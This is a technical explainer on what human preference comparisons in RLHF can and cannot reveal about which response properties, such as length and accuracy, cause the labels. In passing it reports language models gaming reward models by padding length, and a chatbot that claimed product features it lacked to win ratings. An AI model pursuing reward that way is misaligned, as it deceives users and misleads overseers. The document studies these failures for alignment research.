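# Identifying which hidden factors cause human preference labels: what the data can and cannot show

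## Preference comparisons, latent factors and identifiability

Developers of large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, rely on human judgement to teach the models which answers people want. They collect most of this judgement through comparisons, in which a person (the labeller) reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. The recorded choice is called a preference label. Developers use many such labels to train a reward model, which scores any response, and then train the language model to write responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

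A preference label records which response a person chose, but not why. The two responses usually differ in accuracy, length, tone and agreement with the user, and these properties are often correlated. Working out which of them caused the choice is a problem in causal inference. The cause is identifiable if an unlimited amount of the same kind of data would be enough to determine it.

### From comparison to reward model

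*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open dataset of 40,476 comparisons. The prompts came from logs of real chatbot use, and two different models from a pool of 17 answered each one. Three to five annotators independently judged each pair on a six-step scale, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and wrote a sentence or two of justification. They could also mark both responses as invalid. The team kept the three judgements that agreed most, threw out the comparison if even those three lay far apart, and rounded their average to get the final label. A label in such a dataset is therefore a summary of several people's choices, with much of the disagreement already filtered out. The guidelines also told annotators of code to check whether the snippets had enough comments, so comments could affect those labels partly because of the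 instructions.

The standard way to turn labels into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests. Write r(x, y) for the unobserved reward of response y to prompt x. The probability that a labeller chooses y over y′ is

P(y beats y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. To fit the reward, developers choose the function r that makes the observed labels most probable, which means maximising the log-likelihood

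Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

with y_w the winner and y_l the loser of each comparison. In practice, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain, developers take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer and add a part that outputs a single number. If that number is a weighted sum of features of the text, the fitting reduces to logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features.

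The formula uses only differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change any of the probabilities, so a score of 3.2 can be interpreted only relative to the scores of other responses to that prompt.

### Accuracy and length

A small example makes the problem concrete. Suppose responses vary in just two ways, accuracy A (say, on a scale from 0 to 5) and length L (in hundreds of words), and the reward is a weighted sum of the two. The reward difference within a pair is then

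w_A·dA + w_L·dL,

where dA and dL are the differences in accuracy and length. Suppose the true weights are w_A = 1 and w_L = 0. A response that is one point more accurate wins 73% of the time, whatever its length. Accuracy is a label-causing factor: change it alone and the probability of the label changes. Length is not. But if the longer response in a pair is usually also the more accurate one, length will go with the label all the same, and that makes it a correlated factor.

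The weighted sum is a simplification, since real preferences may not be additive. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of conciseness, where the best level for a summary differs from the best level for a piece of creative writing. Most of the difficulties in identifying the factors arise even with a weighted sum.

The distinction between the two kinds of factor matters because a language model is trained to raise the reward model's score. A reward model that relies on length predicts labels well as long as long answers are accurate ones. But a language model trained against it can raise its score by adding words without adding accuracy, and length then stops predicting accuracy. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compared responses of similar length before and after such training. It found that factors other than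 length accounted for only 2% of the gain in reward on one question-answering dataset, 27% on a dialogue dataset and 53% on technical questions. Some of the gain from length may be deserved, since a longer answer can be more informative, but reward models also favour features that people do not. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested pairs rewritten to exaggerate one of five features (length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness). The features had a mean correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with human ones, though the human figures rest on 100 pairs per feature. Reward models can also err against long answers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports cases in which standard reward models gave lower scores to longer solutions to mathematics problems.

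### Factors, graphs and interventions

Accuracy is a latent factor, a property of a response that nobody has recorded and that an analyst must infer from the text. Length is easier to infer because a program can count words. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar posit a map g from a prompt and response to a short list of factors. In the example, g would return A = 4, L = 3 for a 300-word answer with one small error. They also assume that the text affects the reward only through those factors. This is a strong assumption, but it lets the analyst estimate preferences from combinations of factor values, which recur in a dataset. Almost no text appears twice, so nobody can estimate a preference for each text separately. The analyst then needs overlap in the factors, which means that every relevant combination, including the short accurate answer and the long inaccurate one, must have some chance of occurring.

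The map is usually unknown. Causal representation learning aims to learn it from raw data, along with the causal relations among the factors. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), an early statement of the programme, notes that labels for such high-level variables are usually missing.

A causal graph is a diagram in which each variable is a point and each direct influence is an arrow. The value of each variable is determined by the variables with arrows into it, together with some independent noise. In one graph for the running example, arrows run from the source model (the language model that wrote the response) to accuracy and to length, because stronger models write longer and more accurate answers. A third arrow runs from accuracy to the label. No arrow runs from length to the label, but the two are correlated because both depend on the source model.

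Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, illustrate the same problem with two genes that have an identical correlation with a trait. Knocking out the first reduces the trait because that gene is a cause, but knocking out the second has no effect because it only shares a cause with the trait. On their definition, X has a causal effect on Y if there are two values of X such that setting X to one gives a different distribution of Y from setting it to the other. An intervention sets or shifts a factor from outside, whereas an observation records the value the factor happened to have. The distribution of Y is usually written P(Y | do(X = x)) under an intervention and P(Y | X = x) under an observation. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, stresses that no amount of observational data is enough to derive the first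 from the second without assumptions about the causal structure.

With the weights above, if each extra hundred words in the observed pairs comes with one extra point of accuracy, the response that is a hundred words longer wins 73% of the time. But padding one of two equally accurate responses with a hundred empty words leaves its win rate at 50%. Padding is one way to intervene on length. *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2023) distinguishes hard interventions, which cut a factor off from its causes, from soft ones, which only change how the factor depends on them. Fixing every response at 200 words would be a hard intervention, while asking the source models to be brief would be a soft one, since some would still write more than others.

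In statistics, a confounder is any common cause of two variables. In preference comparisons, the term is used more narrowly for something that influences both which responses a labeller sees and which one they choose. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe medical experts who ask about niche topics, receive long answers full of jargon, and also like detail more than other people do. Expertise then affects both the length of the responses they see and how much they value length. An analyst who pools everyone's labels could conclude that labellers in general prefer longer responses, when the preference is found mainly among the experts, who also see more long responses than others do.

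An environment is one of several sources of data, each with a different distribution. For example, comparisons between a terse source model's answers could form one environment, and comparisons between a wordy model's answers could form another. Accuracy and length might be strongly correlated in the first but barely correlated in the second. Methods that use several environments need something to stay fixed across them. Jin and Syrgkanis assume that the map from factors to text stays the same while the distribution of the factors varies. In the example, a given accuracy and length must therefore correspond to the same text whichever model wrote it.

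### What identifiable means

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind, together with the stated assumptions, leave only one possible value for it. Maclaren and Nicholson (2019), in *What can be estimated?*, quote a formal version from the causal literature. Let M be a fully specified model, P(M) the distribution of data it implies, and Q(M) the quantity of interest. Then Q is identifiable if, for any two models that satisfy the assumptions,

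P(M₁) = P(M₂) implies Q(M₁) = Q(M₂).

In the example, Q might be w_L, and the assumptions are the Bradley-Terry formula and the weighted sum. If the length and accuracy differences are always equal in the data, the weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) imply the same label probabilities, so w_L is not identifiable, although the sum w_A + w_L is.

Identifiability depends on the data and the assumptions, whatever the learning method. A program run on those data will still return an answer. A common setting that penalises large weights would make it return (0.5, 0.5), but the even split comes from the penalty and not from the labellers. Adding a batch of padded responses to the data would make w_L identifiable. So would assuming that w_L is zero, but then its value comes entirely from the assumption. A claim that some factor "is identifiable" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the data and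 the assumptions.

The definition also leaves out sample size. According to *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020), the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who coined the term in 1949, wanted to separate errors due to finite samples from limits that remain with infinitely many observations. The two are easy to confuse because the transition between them is gradual. In ordinary linear regression, a correlation of ρ between two predictors multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1/(1 − ρ²), which is about 5 at ρ = 0.9 and about 50 at ρ = 0.99. More data can make up for these increases, but at ρ = 1 the multiplier is infinite and no amount of data helps.

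Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ran an experiment on the recoverable side of that line. They took responses with scores for truthfulness and instruction-following, generated labels from a known weighted sum of the two, and varied the correlation between the scores in the training data. On new comparisons with the same correlation as in training, accuracy barely moved, from 69.3% at a correlation of zero to 67.6% at 0.9. On comparisons where the correlation was negative it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. They class this as a statistical problem and not a failure of identifiability, since every combination could still occur. (The gap of nearly five points at zero correlation suggests that something besides correlation made the second test harder.)

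Identifiability does not guarantee a usable estimate. Maclaren and Nicholson show that an identifiable quantity can be unstable, meaning that a tiny change in the data distribution can change its value greatly. In *Beyond identifiability*, Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) found only one earlier work with error bounds for estimating latent factors. It covers a linear setting, and the error shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data.

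*Computational Identifiability* (Bynum, Ranganath and Cho, 2026) builds these practical limits into the definition. It defines a quantity as identifiable if a finite search finds an estimator that comes within a chosen error, with a chosen probability, at a given sample size. This is closer to what someone planning a labelling budget wants to know. But the result depends on the range of causal models the search assumes and the estimators it tries, so a search may fail only because it was too narrow. The older definition is better for judging whether collecting more of the same data is pointless.

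### Grades of recovery

When the map from text to factors must also be learned, the factors typically can't be recovered exactly. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) explains that a factor can be rescaled without changing the observable text, because a matching change in the map from factors to text cancels the rescaling. The order of the factors can't be determined for the same reason. Results therefore differ in how precisely they identify the factors.

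| Grade | What the method returns | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Each factor in its own units, under its own name | Accuracy from 0 to 5, length in hundreds of words |
| Up to scaling and reordering | Each factor separately, times an unknown constant, in unknown order | Two numbers, one a multiple of accuracy and one of length, without names |
| Block | Groups of factors, each group separate but its members mixed | With completeness and formatting added: one pair of numbers for accuracy and completeness, another for length and formatting |
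| None | Numbers that may blend any factor with any other | Two blends of accuracy and length |

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, write the block grade as Ẑ_B = Ψ(Z_B), where Z_B is the true group of factors, Ẑ_B is the recovered group, and Ψ is any invertible function. The groups may be recovered in any order. The paper also defines a grade for single factors that allows any invertible function of each factor, not just a constant multiple. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) accordingly ranks recovery up to scaling and reordering above this single-factor grade. Recovering each factor implies recovering each block, and *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024) notes that the reverse holds when every block contains a single factor.

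Some results fall between the grades. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that with soft interventions, a recovered factor can remain mixed with a direct cause that also directly influences everything the factor influences. They also show that no method can do better in that setting. Suppose accuracy affects length, because correct answers need more words, and length affects no other factor. The recovered "length" may then partly measure accuracy, in which case penalizing it would also penalize accuracy.

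The grade of identifiability needed depends on the purpose. Block identifiability is enough to separate label-causing factors from merely correlated ones, provided one block contains all the label-causing factors and nothing else. It does not separate the effects of individual factors within that block. Recovery up to scaling and reordering does separate the factors, but their weights are still hard to interpret. If the recovered length is c times the true length, the fitted weight is w_L/c. The product of the two is unchanged, so length's contribution to a given reward difference is preserved, but the size of the weight means little and its sign flips if c is negative. The recovered factors also have no names. Someone has to read responses that score high and low on a factor and decide that it is length, and no identifiability theorem guarantees that this interpretation is correct.

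## Deciding what "drives the label" is to mean

An analyst has to define a quantity before asking whether data can identify it. "Length drives the label" is too vague to define one, because it could refer to what people choose, what a reward model scores highly, or what people would accept as a good reason for choosing. Papers on reward models often switch between these meanings, and a method that suits one can fail for another.

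### Labels, scores and endorsed reasons

Label-causing factors affect people's choices, so testing for them directly requires showing people altered responses. A factor causes the score if changing it alone changes a reward model's output, and testing this requires only the model. A factor is an endorsed reason if people who had reflected and knew the relevant facts would agree that it should count in a response's favour.

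Suppose labellers get tired late in a shift, stop reading closely and pick the longer answer because it is longer. Padding a response then raises its win rate, so length is a label-causing factor. A reward model trained on these labels will probably reward length too. Yet the labellers wouldn't defend the habit, and developers wouldn't want a chatbot to learn from it. A method that perfectly separated the factors that cause labels from those that only correlate with them would keep length in the reward. To remove it, someone has to decide that length should not count, and they can't get that decision from the labels.

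Scores can also diverge from labels. On their rewritten pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models and language models acting as judges disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For reward models, the figure was above 50% on vague and jargon-heavy rewrites but only about 15% on list formatting. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models after swapping winner and loser in a random share of comparisons. At a share of 50%, the labels are random, so no property of the responses can cause them. The scores still correlated with length, at 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the original labels. A correlation between a reward model's scores and length is therefore weak evidence that its labellers prefer longer responses.

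The gap between labels and endorsed reasons can show up when people learn more. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had people shop with the help of a chatbot trained on immediate feedback. Their average rating of the service right after deciding was 3.74 out of 5. After buyers learned whether the product met their requirements, the average fell to 2.65, and the regret rate was 64%. In simulations, the same kind of training had led a chatbot to claim features that the products lacked. A false claim can raise the immediate rating and lower the later one. Hindsight isn't quite the same as reflection, because it gives participants a new fact, but researchers can measure it.

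In medicine, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that winning clinical answers were longer than losing ones, and that preference was negatively associated with safety-critical quality. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared people's stated priorities with the ratings they gave. Length, which the survey hadn't asked about, had the strongest association with ratings, at 5.56 points per standard deviation, compared with 1.93 for lists and headings. These associations may not be causal, but they suggest that a list of stated priorities can miss a factor that matters a lot for the label.

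### "Spurious" as non-causal and as unwanted

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that doesn't reflect an effect of one variable on the other. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) uses "spurious" this way, for what this report calls a correlated factor. Its example is a set of reviews in which pizza tends to get praise and sushi tends to get complaints. This definition fits the label target, and under it the tired labellers' preference for length is not spurious.

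*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) informally defines a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something "an analyst thinks shouldn't matter". This definition applies to the model's score. If the analyst thinks length shouldn't matter, the score's dependence on length is spurious whether or not length influences the labellers.

Work on reward models mixes the two senses. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, describe causal attributes as those "genuinely determining quality", which fits the sense of endorsed reasons. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* first describes spurious features as "not causally related to human labels", which is a claim about labels, and later as factors that "do not causally influence the true reward", with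 length as an example. These two descriptions agree only if labellers never respond to length for its own sake. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) treats this as an open question, since people often favour detailed answers and sometimes ask for long ones.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) classes length among the "undesirable mediators" of a score given by a language model acting as a judge. A mediator is a variable that passes an effect along, so on this account length is a cause of the score, but an unwanted one.

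Loose definitions are common across machine learning. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 65 papers in a first round and found very few that relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers instead asked whether a correlation was relevant to the task, held up on new data, matched what a human would use, or avoided social harm. These tests can conflict. For example, a model that favours longer responses, as tired labellers do, matches human behaviour but relies on something irrelevant to the task.

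### Which responses the average covers

A factor can help some responses and hurt others, so an average effect depends on the responses it covers. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, define three averages for reward model scores, and the same definitions work for labels. Let W be 1 if a response has some feature and 0 if it lacks it. Let Y(1) and Y(0) be the probabilities that labellers choose the response with and without the feature, with the rest of the response and its opponent unchanged. Then

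average effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0)],

effect on responses that have the feature = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | W = 1],

effect on responses that lack it = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | W = 0].

Statisticians call these the average treatment effect, the effect on the treated and the effect on the untreated. The average treatment effect is the average of the other two, weighted by the share of responses in each group.

Suppose that a bulleted list raises the win probability by 10 percentage points in a long answer and lowers it by 10 points in a short one, and that 80% of responses with lists are long, compared with 20% of responses without them. The average effect of lists on the responses that have them is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = +6 points. Adding lists to the responses that lack them would have an average effect of −6 points. If half of all responses have lists, the overall average is zero, even though lists affect both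 long and short answers. A developer who wants to remove lists from existing answers needs the +6, because removing them would lower the win probability by 6 points on average, while one who wants to add lists to answers without them needs the −6.

Effects may also vary with the prompt. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, the association between length and ratings was 1.68 points stronger in conversations about controversial topics.

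### Total and direct effects

Adding detail to a response makes it longer and tends to make it more complete. The total effect of detail on the label includes everything that follows from adding it, while a direct effect leaves out part of that by holding another factor, such as length, fixed.

For example, suppose the reward is C − 0.2·L, where C is completeness in points and L is length in hundreds of words, so labellers like completeness and mildly dislike length. An editor makes one of three changes to a response, and people compare the edited response with the original. The last column gives the results for labellers who don't care about length.

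| Edit | Change in C | Change in L | Reward difference | Edited version wins | Wins if length has no weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 200 words of new detail | +1 | +2 | +0.6 | 65% | 73% |
| Swap 200 words of filler for the detail | +1 | 0 | +1.0 | 73% | 73% |
| Add 200 words of filler | 0 | +2 | −0.4 | 40% | 50% |

Adding detail shows its total effect, which is positive. Replacing filler with detail shows the direct effect of detail with length held fixed. Adding filler shows the direct effect of length with completeness held fixed, which is negative, or zero in the last column. If responses in a dataset gain words only by gaining detail, the longer one wins 65% of the time, and an analyst who concludes that labellers like length gets the sign wrong. A developer needs the total effect of detail to decide whether to ask a model for more of it, and the direct effect of length to decide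 whether to penalise length in the reward.

Dubois and colleagues wanted to estimate a direct effect. They used AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a baseline model's, and asked what the win rate would be if both sets of answers were the same length. The baseline model's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was prompted to be concise and 64.3% when it was prompted to give as much detail as possible. After they adjusted for length, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. But those prompts change detail as well as length, so adjusting for length can also remove credit for the completeness that came with the extra words.

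*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) reports human judgements that show how much the choice of effect matters. People preferred GPT-4's concise answers to the benchmark's usual reference answers only 10.8% of the time. The length-adjusted win rate was 35.2%, which is a poor prediction of those choices but much closer to the 29.6% of the time that people preferred the concise answers to reference answers of similar length. For answers written to be of higher quality, the gap was larger, with an adjusted rate of 49.4% and a rate of 58.9% against length-matched references.

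Sometimes the data hardly separate the effect of length from the effect of quality. In the original human comparisons of *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer output was also the higher-quality one in 99.3% of cases. The team then produced longer versions of the weaker outputs and asked the same annotators to judge again. They caution that even this doesn't isolate a bias towards length, because the longer versions may contain more useful analysis.

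### Labels without a settled preference

So far we have assumed that each label reflects a preference, even if the labeller was tired. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labels don't. They draw on sixty years of research on surveys and decisions. In 1964 Philip Converse found that people who were asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly random answers. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. The person has no opinion but answers anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Other studies found that people construct preferences while answering. For example, they choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate". People may also interpret a criterion differently, so that "helpful" means informative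 to one labeller and emotionally supportive to another.

In the paper's notation, a labeller's preference on an item is 0, 1 or ∅, where ∅ means no preference. The recorded response also depends on conditions such as the question's timing, wording and order. A single response can't show whether it reflects a preference, so the authors propose asking again under changed conditions.

- **Temporal consistency:** the labeller judges the same item at another time. Low consistency suggests a non-attitude.
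- **Framing consistency:** the labeller judges an equivalent item in different words. Low consistency suggests a constructed preference.
- **Order consistency:** the two responses swap places. A changed choice suggests that the labeller is taking shortcuts.
- **Cross-item consistency:** the labeller judges different items that involve the same value. Low consistency suggests that there is no coherent position.

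For binary choices, each of the first three scores is the share of repeated items that get the same answer. Coin flips would produce a temporal score near 0.5. A labeller who always reads "helpful" as "informative" passes every check, so finding differences in interpretation requires other methods, such as interviews.

The paper tested two datasets of ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot responses, the same annotator's ratings of near-identical items differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of pairs. One annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Of 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were all identical, the paper classes 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, the same annotator's ratings of similar prompts differed by at least 15 points in 35.7% of pairs.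 Excluding highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

These results show that ratings can be unstable, but they are weaker evidence of how many preference labels lack a preference. A person can use a 100-point scale erratically and still pick the same response each time in a comparison. The 44 cases all had a gap of at least 15 points, so 25 out of 44 is not a rate among labels in general. The authors also used the type of content to classify cases, which makes it less surprising that they classified all the inconsistent ratings of generic exchanges as non-attitudes. They accept that choices between clearly better and worse responses probably reflect stable preferences.

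In an experiment by Wu, fifty people chose between two responses and then explained their choice on a page that sometimes showed the rejected response as the one they had picked. They failed to notice 91% of 200 such swaps, and some justified the swapped response by its content. This suggests that they were not strongly attached to their choices, though they may have missed some swaps because they had forgotten which response they chose and could no longer see the two side by side. The experiment did not test whether they would have chosen differently if asked again.

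The way researchers elicit a choice can also change it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked people to compare a vehicle's paths in a simple game with fixed rewards. Training people to follow a rule for judging paths, or showing them the quantities the rule uses, brought their choices close to the rule. Rewording the question had less consistent effects. The task is far from judging chatbot responses, but the results show that instructions and the interface can help cause the label, alongside factors in the responses.

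A label has causes even when the labeller has no preference, so we can still ask what they are. Suppose 30% of labels come from people who have no preference. If those people choose at random, a response that is one point more accurate wins 0.7 × 73% + 0.3 × 50% = 66% of the time instead of 73%, so the effect of accuracy shrinks. If they pick the longer response instead, a padded response beats an equally accurate one 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 100% = 65% of the time. Length then affects the labels even though nobody prefers it, because the labellers without a preference use it to choose.

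For a constructed preference, a factor's effect may vary with the wording of the question, so there may be no single effect to report. Endorsed reasons are even harder to identify, because someone with no view may form one on reflection, and that view may depend on how the reflection was prompted.

### A template for the effect

A claim about what drives the label should specify five things.

- **Factor:** the property in question, such as length.
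- **Change:** what it changes from and to, and what stays fixed. "More helpful" is too vague, since many different edits would fit it.
- **Population:** who the labellers are, and what instructions and interface they have.
- **Prompts:** which prompts, and whether the average covers all responses to them, those that have the feature or those that lack it.
- **Label:** the recorded choice, the reward model's score or a judgement after reflection.

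For the example above, the full claim might be: "Adding 200 words of filler to a response, without changing its accuracy or completeness, lowers the probability that crowd workers choose it over the original from 50% to 40%. The workers are asked 'Which response is better?', and the probability is averaged over all responses to a set of medical questions."

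## What comparison data alone leave undetermined

Different explanations of preference labels can fit passively collected comparisons equally well, even when a developer has stated exactly which effect to estimate and has unlimited data. In passive collection, labellers judge whatever the source models wrote, and nobody edits the responses or randomises who judges which pair.

### What the labels fix

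If labellers compare the same two responses often enough, the share of times each one wins settles down to a fixed win rate. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define this win rate directly from the dataset:

ω(y beats y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / (P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)),

where P(x, y, y′) is the probability that a comparison has prompt x, winner y and loser y′. The definition doesn't mention a reward. If some reward function reproduces these win rates through the Bradley-Terry formula, then fitting the formula recovers them for essentially every pair that the dataset compares. Inverting the sigmoid then turns each win rate into a reward difference.

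If a pair of responses never occurs in the data, the fraction of labels preferring one over the other is undefined (0/0). A reward model will still score both responses, but its prediction comes from the model's form and its training on other pairs.

Sometimes no reward function fits the comparison data exactly. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example with three answers to one prompt. With one choice of numbers, A beats B 55% of the time, A beats C 55% of the time, and B beats C 73% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the difference in reward between two answers equals the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that one beats the other. The log-odds are 0.2 for A over B and 1.0 for B over C, so they should be 1.2 for A over C, but they are only 0.2. Fitting rewards to equal numbers of each comparison gives about 0.52 for A and 0.63 for B, with C set to 0. This fit ranks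 B above A, even though A wins most of its comparisons with each of the other answers.

Pukdee and colleagues show that in such cases the fit returns the closest Bradley-Terry approximation, weighted by how often each pair appears, so the fitted reward depends partly on which pairs the developer chose to compare. This may matter in practice, since Xing found inconsistencies of this kind in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and they were larger than sampling noise would produce. The remaining limits apply even when the Bradley-Terry formula fits perfectly.

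### The level and spread of the reward

Because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, the labels can't determine the level of the reward. As Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note, any added amount b(x) that depends only on the prompt x cancels out of every comparison. One reward model could score answers to medical questions around 50 and poems around −50, another could do the reverse, and both would predict every comparison identically. A developer who sorts a whole dataset by score to find the worst answers is partly sorting by b. A property of the prompt, such as its topic, could also add a fixed amount to the reward without affecting the labels. Topic can affect the labels only by changing how much labellers value something in the responses.

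Scores for responses to the same prompt can also shift by different constants. Suppose labellers compare P with Q and R with S, but never compare a response from the first pair with one from the second. Adding 5 to the scores of both P and Q changes no win rate, so the data don't determine whether P is better than R. Xing proves that scores for a set of responses are unique up to one constant if a chain of comparisons connects them all. Many datasets have only one pair per prompt, so a reward model can link the pairs only by treating similar texts alike. *ResponseRank* (2025) concludes that scores are comparable only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect.

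Some reward models predict a spread as well as an average, in order to distinguish a response that everyone finds mediocre from one that divides people. In a Gaussian reward model, the value that people place on a response follows a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s. The win rate is

P(y₁ beats y₂) = Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that two changes leave every win rate as it was: adding a constant to all the means, and multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number. For example, means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 give a win rate of 76%, and so do means of 3 and 0 with standard deviations of 3. A large predicted spread is therefore not, taken alone,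 evidence of strong disagreement.

Their remedy is to add two anchors, which are fixed quality thresholds τ₁ < τ₂. For each response, the extra data show how often its value reaches each threshold. Let z₁ and z₂ be the results of applying the inverse of Φ to those two frequencies. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2, and a response reaches the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time. Then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, so s = 2 and r = 2. Two thresholds are enough because each response has two unknowns, r and s.

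The proof assumes that the anchor labels reflect the same underlying values as the comparisons, but in the experiments they came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges. If a judge favours length more than the labellers do, the recovered scores will partly reflect that preference. Each response also got only one fixed score, so the model has to learn the spread from differences among similar responses rather than from repeated judgements of the same one. When Fang and colleagues trained a small model on HelpSteer3 comparisons, its accuracy on a standard test of reward models was 78.7% without anchors and between 79.9% and 83.8% with them. Some of that gain may come from the judges' extra information about quality rather than from better identifiability. Anchors fix only the level and spread of the total reward, not how much of it comes from accuracy and how much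 from length.

### When the ambiguity changes behaviour

Adding b(x) is harmless if a chatbot writes a single answer to each prompt, because every possible answer gains the same amount and so the best one doesn't change. But it can change which behaviour is best when an agent acts over many steps. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, examine the common assumption that labellers who compare two stretches of behaviour prefer the one with the higher total reward. In one of their examples, an agent loses 1 point for every step it takes before reaching a goal, so it should take the shortest route. Adding 2 points to every step doesn't change the win rates between stretches of equal length, because both gain the same amount. But each step now earns 1 point, so the best plan is never to reach the goal. The same could happen with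 a chatbot if developers summed its rewards over the turns of a conversation. Adding a positive constant to each turn would favour longer conversations, and adding a negative one would favour shorter ones.

Another of their examples uses labels without noise. A safe action earns 0 points, while a risky one is equally likely to lead to a win or a loss of 10 points. The risky action is better if the win is worth 11 points, since it then earns +0.5 on average, but worse if the win is worth 9, when it averages −0.5. In both cases, a labeller who always picks the outcome with the higher reward ranks the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss, so we can't tell from the labels which action is better.

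With Bradley-Terry noise, the data would reveal the difference, but barely, because labellers would choose the safe result over the win only about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is worth 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is worth 9. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that noisy comparisons of this kind are less ambiguous than noiseless ones, because the frequency of mistakes reveals the size of a reward difference. They stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. So do the weights in the accuracy and length example. If labellers are twice as consistent as the formula assumes, the fitted weights double, even though nobody cares more about accuracy.

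A reward is partially identifiable when the data rule out some reward functions but leave several. Skalse and colleagues work out which reward functions remain for different kinds of data. Noisy comparisons of every possible stretch of behaviour, including single steps, determine the reward for each step that can occur but do not constrain it for steps that can't. If conditions change after training and such a step becomes possible, its learned reward is arbitrary. Expert demonstrations constrain the reward less. If rewards depend on the consequences of actions, the reward learned from demonstrations can be almost unconstrained wherever those consequences differ between training and the new environment.

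### Accuracy and length that always differ together

The ambiguities so far concern the total reward. Dividing it among factors creates others, even if an analyst can measure the factors perfectly.

In the earlier example, accuracy and length differ by the same amount d in every pair, so the labels determine only the sum of the two weights. The table compares three sets of weights that sum to 1. The last column shows what each set predicts when a short accurate answer (A = 4, L = 1) is compared with a long wrong one (A = 1, L = 4), a kind of pair not found in the data.

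| Weights (w_A, w_L) | Better and longer response wins, d = 1 | Same, d = 2 | Short accurate answer beats long wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0): only accuracy matters | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| (0.5, 0.5): both matter equally | 73% | 88% | 50% |
| (0, 1): only length matters | 73% | 88% | 5% |

The weights can also have opposite signs. With (2, −1), labellers dislike length and prefer the short accurate answer more than 99.9% of the time. Each observed label has the same probability under all four explanations.

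Whether the weights can be identified depends on how accuracy and length differ within pairs, and the correlation between those differences can be very different from the correlation across responses. Suppose the two answers to one prompt have (A, L) values of (1, 4) and (2, 5), and the two answers to another have (4, 1) and (5, 2). Across the four responses, accuracy and length have a correlation of −0.8, and a scatter plot would show short accurate answers and long inaccurate ones. But within each pair, one response is both one point more accurate and a hundred words longer. No labeller ever had to choose between accuracy and length, so the weights are as unidentifiable as before.

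If even a few pairs break the pattern, the weighted sum becomes identifiable, though estimating it may take a lot of data.

### Factors that nobody has measured

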